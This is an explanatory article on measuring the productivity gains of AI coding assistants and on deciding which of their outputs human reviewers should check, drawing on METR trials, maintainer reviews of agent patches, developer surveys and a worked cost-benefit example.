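The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and METR has had trouble updating the result. In a second trial that began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both margins of error include zero. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part when they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

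A pilot in November 2026 avoided that problem by giving everyone the same task of making a training script run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Newer models can evidently help people much more than older ones on at least some work, but the pilot had no group working without AI.

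Other recent figures depend on estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported that AI raised the value of their work to between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR (2026) also analyzed work sessions by seven of its own staff and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, which it calls a soft upper bound on the real benefit. These people may well work faster with AI, but the 2025 trial is a good reason for teams to measure how long work takes, including corrections, rather than rely on impressions.

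### Code that passes its tests but needs more work

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared automatic tests with a fuller review, using 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's first trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions that METR's researchers reviewed was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting problems.

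That was a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches humans had written. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

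Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug. Much of style consists of a project's own conventions, which are among the patterns a model is least likely to have seen often. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Newer agents may also do better.

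### How developers decide what to trust

Developers seem to know that they need to check AI output. In a survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14,304 people answered a question about trust. 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports a large rise in trust since 2025, but the two years are not comparable because it changed the question. The respondents also chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

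Few developers seem to depend on AI alone. In another survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 1% used AI as their only source and 58% combined it with technical documentation.

Trusting what one can easily verify is sensible, but code that mishandles a rare pattern can look as if someone has already verified it. In the `corpnet` example, the code reads well and the test passes. Waters (2026) reports that 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey complained of AI answers that were "almost right".

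Developers mostly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and seldom to run or repair live systems (20%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). This helps because someone who knows the code is more likely to notice a mistake. But code that is familiar to the developer may still be rare in the model's training data. An engineer who has used `corpnet` for ten years may not see it as unusual, and so may not think to mention its units.

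### A hypothetical example of where to spend review time

Suppose a team gives an assistant 100 tasks. The assistant succeeds on 95% of the 90 that follow familiar patterns and on half of the 10 that don't. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o had a larger gap between common and rare cloud functions. The gap between public and private code on SWE-bench Pro was much smaller.

The team should expect 85.5 successes on the 90 familiar tasks and 5 on the 10 unfamiliar ones, for an overall success rate of 90.5%. The unfamiliar tasks are a tenth of the work but account for 5 of the 9.5 expected failures, or 53%.

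Assume for simplicity that a review always catches a failure. The team could then choose its reviews in several ways:

| Tasks reviewed | Number of reviews | Expected failures found | Reviews per failure found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The unfamiliar tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Ten tasks at random | 10 | 0.95 | 10.5 |
| The familiar tasks | 90 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Every task | 100 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The team finds ten times as many failures per hour when it reviews tasks that are unfamiliar to the model as when it reviews familiar ones. It should therefore start with the unfamiliar tasks, but they account for only half of the failures. If it reviews nothing else, it should still expect between four and five failures to get through.

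A team that cannot tell which tasks are unfamiliar loses most of this advantage. It would have to review about 53 randomly chosen tasks to find five failures, the same number it would find by reviewing ten well-chosen tasks. A small random check could also be falsely reassuring, since a team that reviewed ten tasks at random would find no failures about 37% of the time.

Even a rough guess at which tasks are unfamiliar helps a lot. Suppose the team correctly flags eight of the ten unfamiliar tasks and also flags nine familiar ones by mistake. It would then do 17 reviews and find about 4.5 failures, or about one for every four reviews. Nobody seems to have tested how well real teams can make this guess.

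### Signs that a task may be unfamiliar

Private and new libraries are the easiest rare cases to recognise. For a public library, a developer can search for a function's name on GitHub. GPT-4o had by far the most trouble with cloud functions whose names appeared ten times or fewer, so a developer who finds only a handful of uses has good reason to check the call. If a library has changed recently, many search results may be a bad sign, because most could show the old usage.

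Programmers can easily tell when they are using a rare language, and many of a model's mistakes in one are easy to spot too. Most of GPT-5's failed programs in Cangjie did not compile, so nobody could have used them by accident. Mistakes that let the program run are more dangerous, so a wrong unit in ordinary Python may deserve more attention than a whole program in an obscure language.

Odd conventions are harder to notice, particularly for people who follow them every day, but new employees' questions can reveal them. If newcomers regularly ask why the team stores prices as whole numbers of cents or never deletes a customer record, the team will probably need to tell an assistant about those conventions too.

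A small change to a standard problem is the hardest case because the request looks ordinary. As with the altered riddles, a model may solve the original problem instead. For example, a programmer who asks for a standard sorting routine with ties in reverse order should test the ties first, since the familiar solution would get them wrong. In general, it helps to identify how the task differs from the textbook version and check that part of the code.

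The assistant's own tone is a poor substitute for these signs, since current models seldom express doubt in their wrong answers.

### What reduces the number of failures

When an assistant lacks a fact, supplying the right documentation is probably the easiest way to help, although irrelevant pages can make results worse. Ready-made helper code can help even more, as it did for some of the agents that wrote Brainfuck. For example, a team could give the assistant a small wrapper for `corpnet` that takes seconds and converts them to the unit `corpnet` uses, so that the common habit of passing seconds produces the right result.

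Running the code helps if the run can reveal the mistake, as compiler errors can in a language like Cangjie. A compiler won't catch a wrong value such as `timeout=5`, but a download from a real server would fail at once.

Tests should come from someone other than the assistant that wrote the code, since an assistant that has misunderstood the units will probably repeat the mistake in its test. An engineer could write a test in which the server waits two seconds before responding. A five-second timeout should allow that delay, so the wrong code would fail the test. The engineer can write this test without reading the assistant's code, as long as they know how the function should behave.

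Smaller steps help mainly by giving people more chances to check the work. BOBA-Bench divided the work into 20 requests, but mistakes still spread. Nor did it help the agents to start again on the same code without being told of the failure. Cuadron and Gupta therefore advise users to try out a feature before asking for anything that depends on it.

Describing the problem also helps. With two of the models, one round of naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds of saying only that the work was wrong. "Downloads fail after a few milliseconds" is more useful to an agent than "this doesn't work" and takes hardly any longer to write.

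### The case for checking less

Review takes time, and as models improve it may cost more than it saves on familiar work. A review is worthwhile if

chance of failure × share of failures the review catches × cost of a missed failure > cost of the review

Suppose each review in the hypothetical example takes 15 minutes. Finding one failure then takes, on average, half an hour among the unfamiliar tasks and five hours among the familiar ones. If a missed failure takes four hours to fix later, the team should review the unfamiliar tasks and skip the familiar ones. If the assistant's success rate on familiar tasks rose to 99%, finding one failure there would take 25 hours.

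Review already seems to limit how much companies gain from agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents led to 30% more added lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the researchers found no clear increase in the number of tasks firms finished, and could rule out an increase larger than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Reviewers may have spent some of that effort on code that was fine, but the extra revisions suggest they were also finding real problems.

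Reviewers make mistakes too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their projects had previously accepted. If reviewers in the example wrongly rejected even one correct change in ten, then on the familiar tasks they would reject about nine good changes and catch at most four or five bad ones.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes skilled people, is doubling about every 3.6 months. People will probably soon be able to stop checking many of the tasks they check today. But a 50% success rate is far too low to skip review, and a model can reach it on long tasks while still failing some short ones. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on BOBA-Bench, left a third of the chains incomplete. Hong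 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on a broader set of real work tasks, and none met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for an employee.

The argument for checking less is strongest for familiar work that is quick to fix and that nothing else depends on. It is weaker for familiar code that handles payments or supports many later changes, because a missed failure there takes much more than four hours to put right. It does not apply to unfamiliar work until models improve there too. If success rose to 99% on familiar tasks and stayed at 50% on unfamiliar ones, the unfamiliar tasks would be a tenth of the work but produce 85% of the failures.

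A team that stops reviewing familiar work also needs a way to verify that the success rate on that work is 99%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would have to check about 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no failures. That would take 75 hours at 15 minutes per task, and a new model or a major change to the codebase could make the result out of date.
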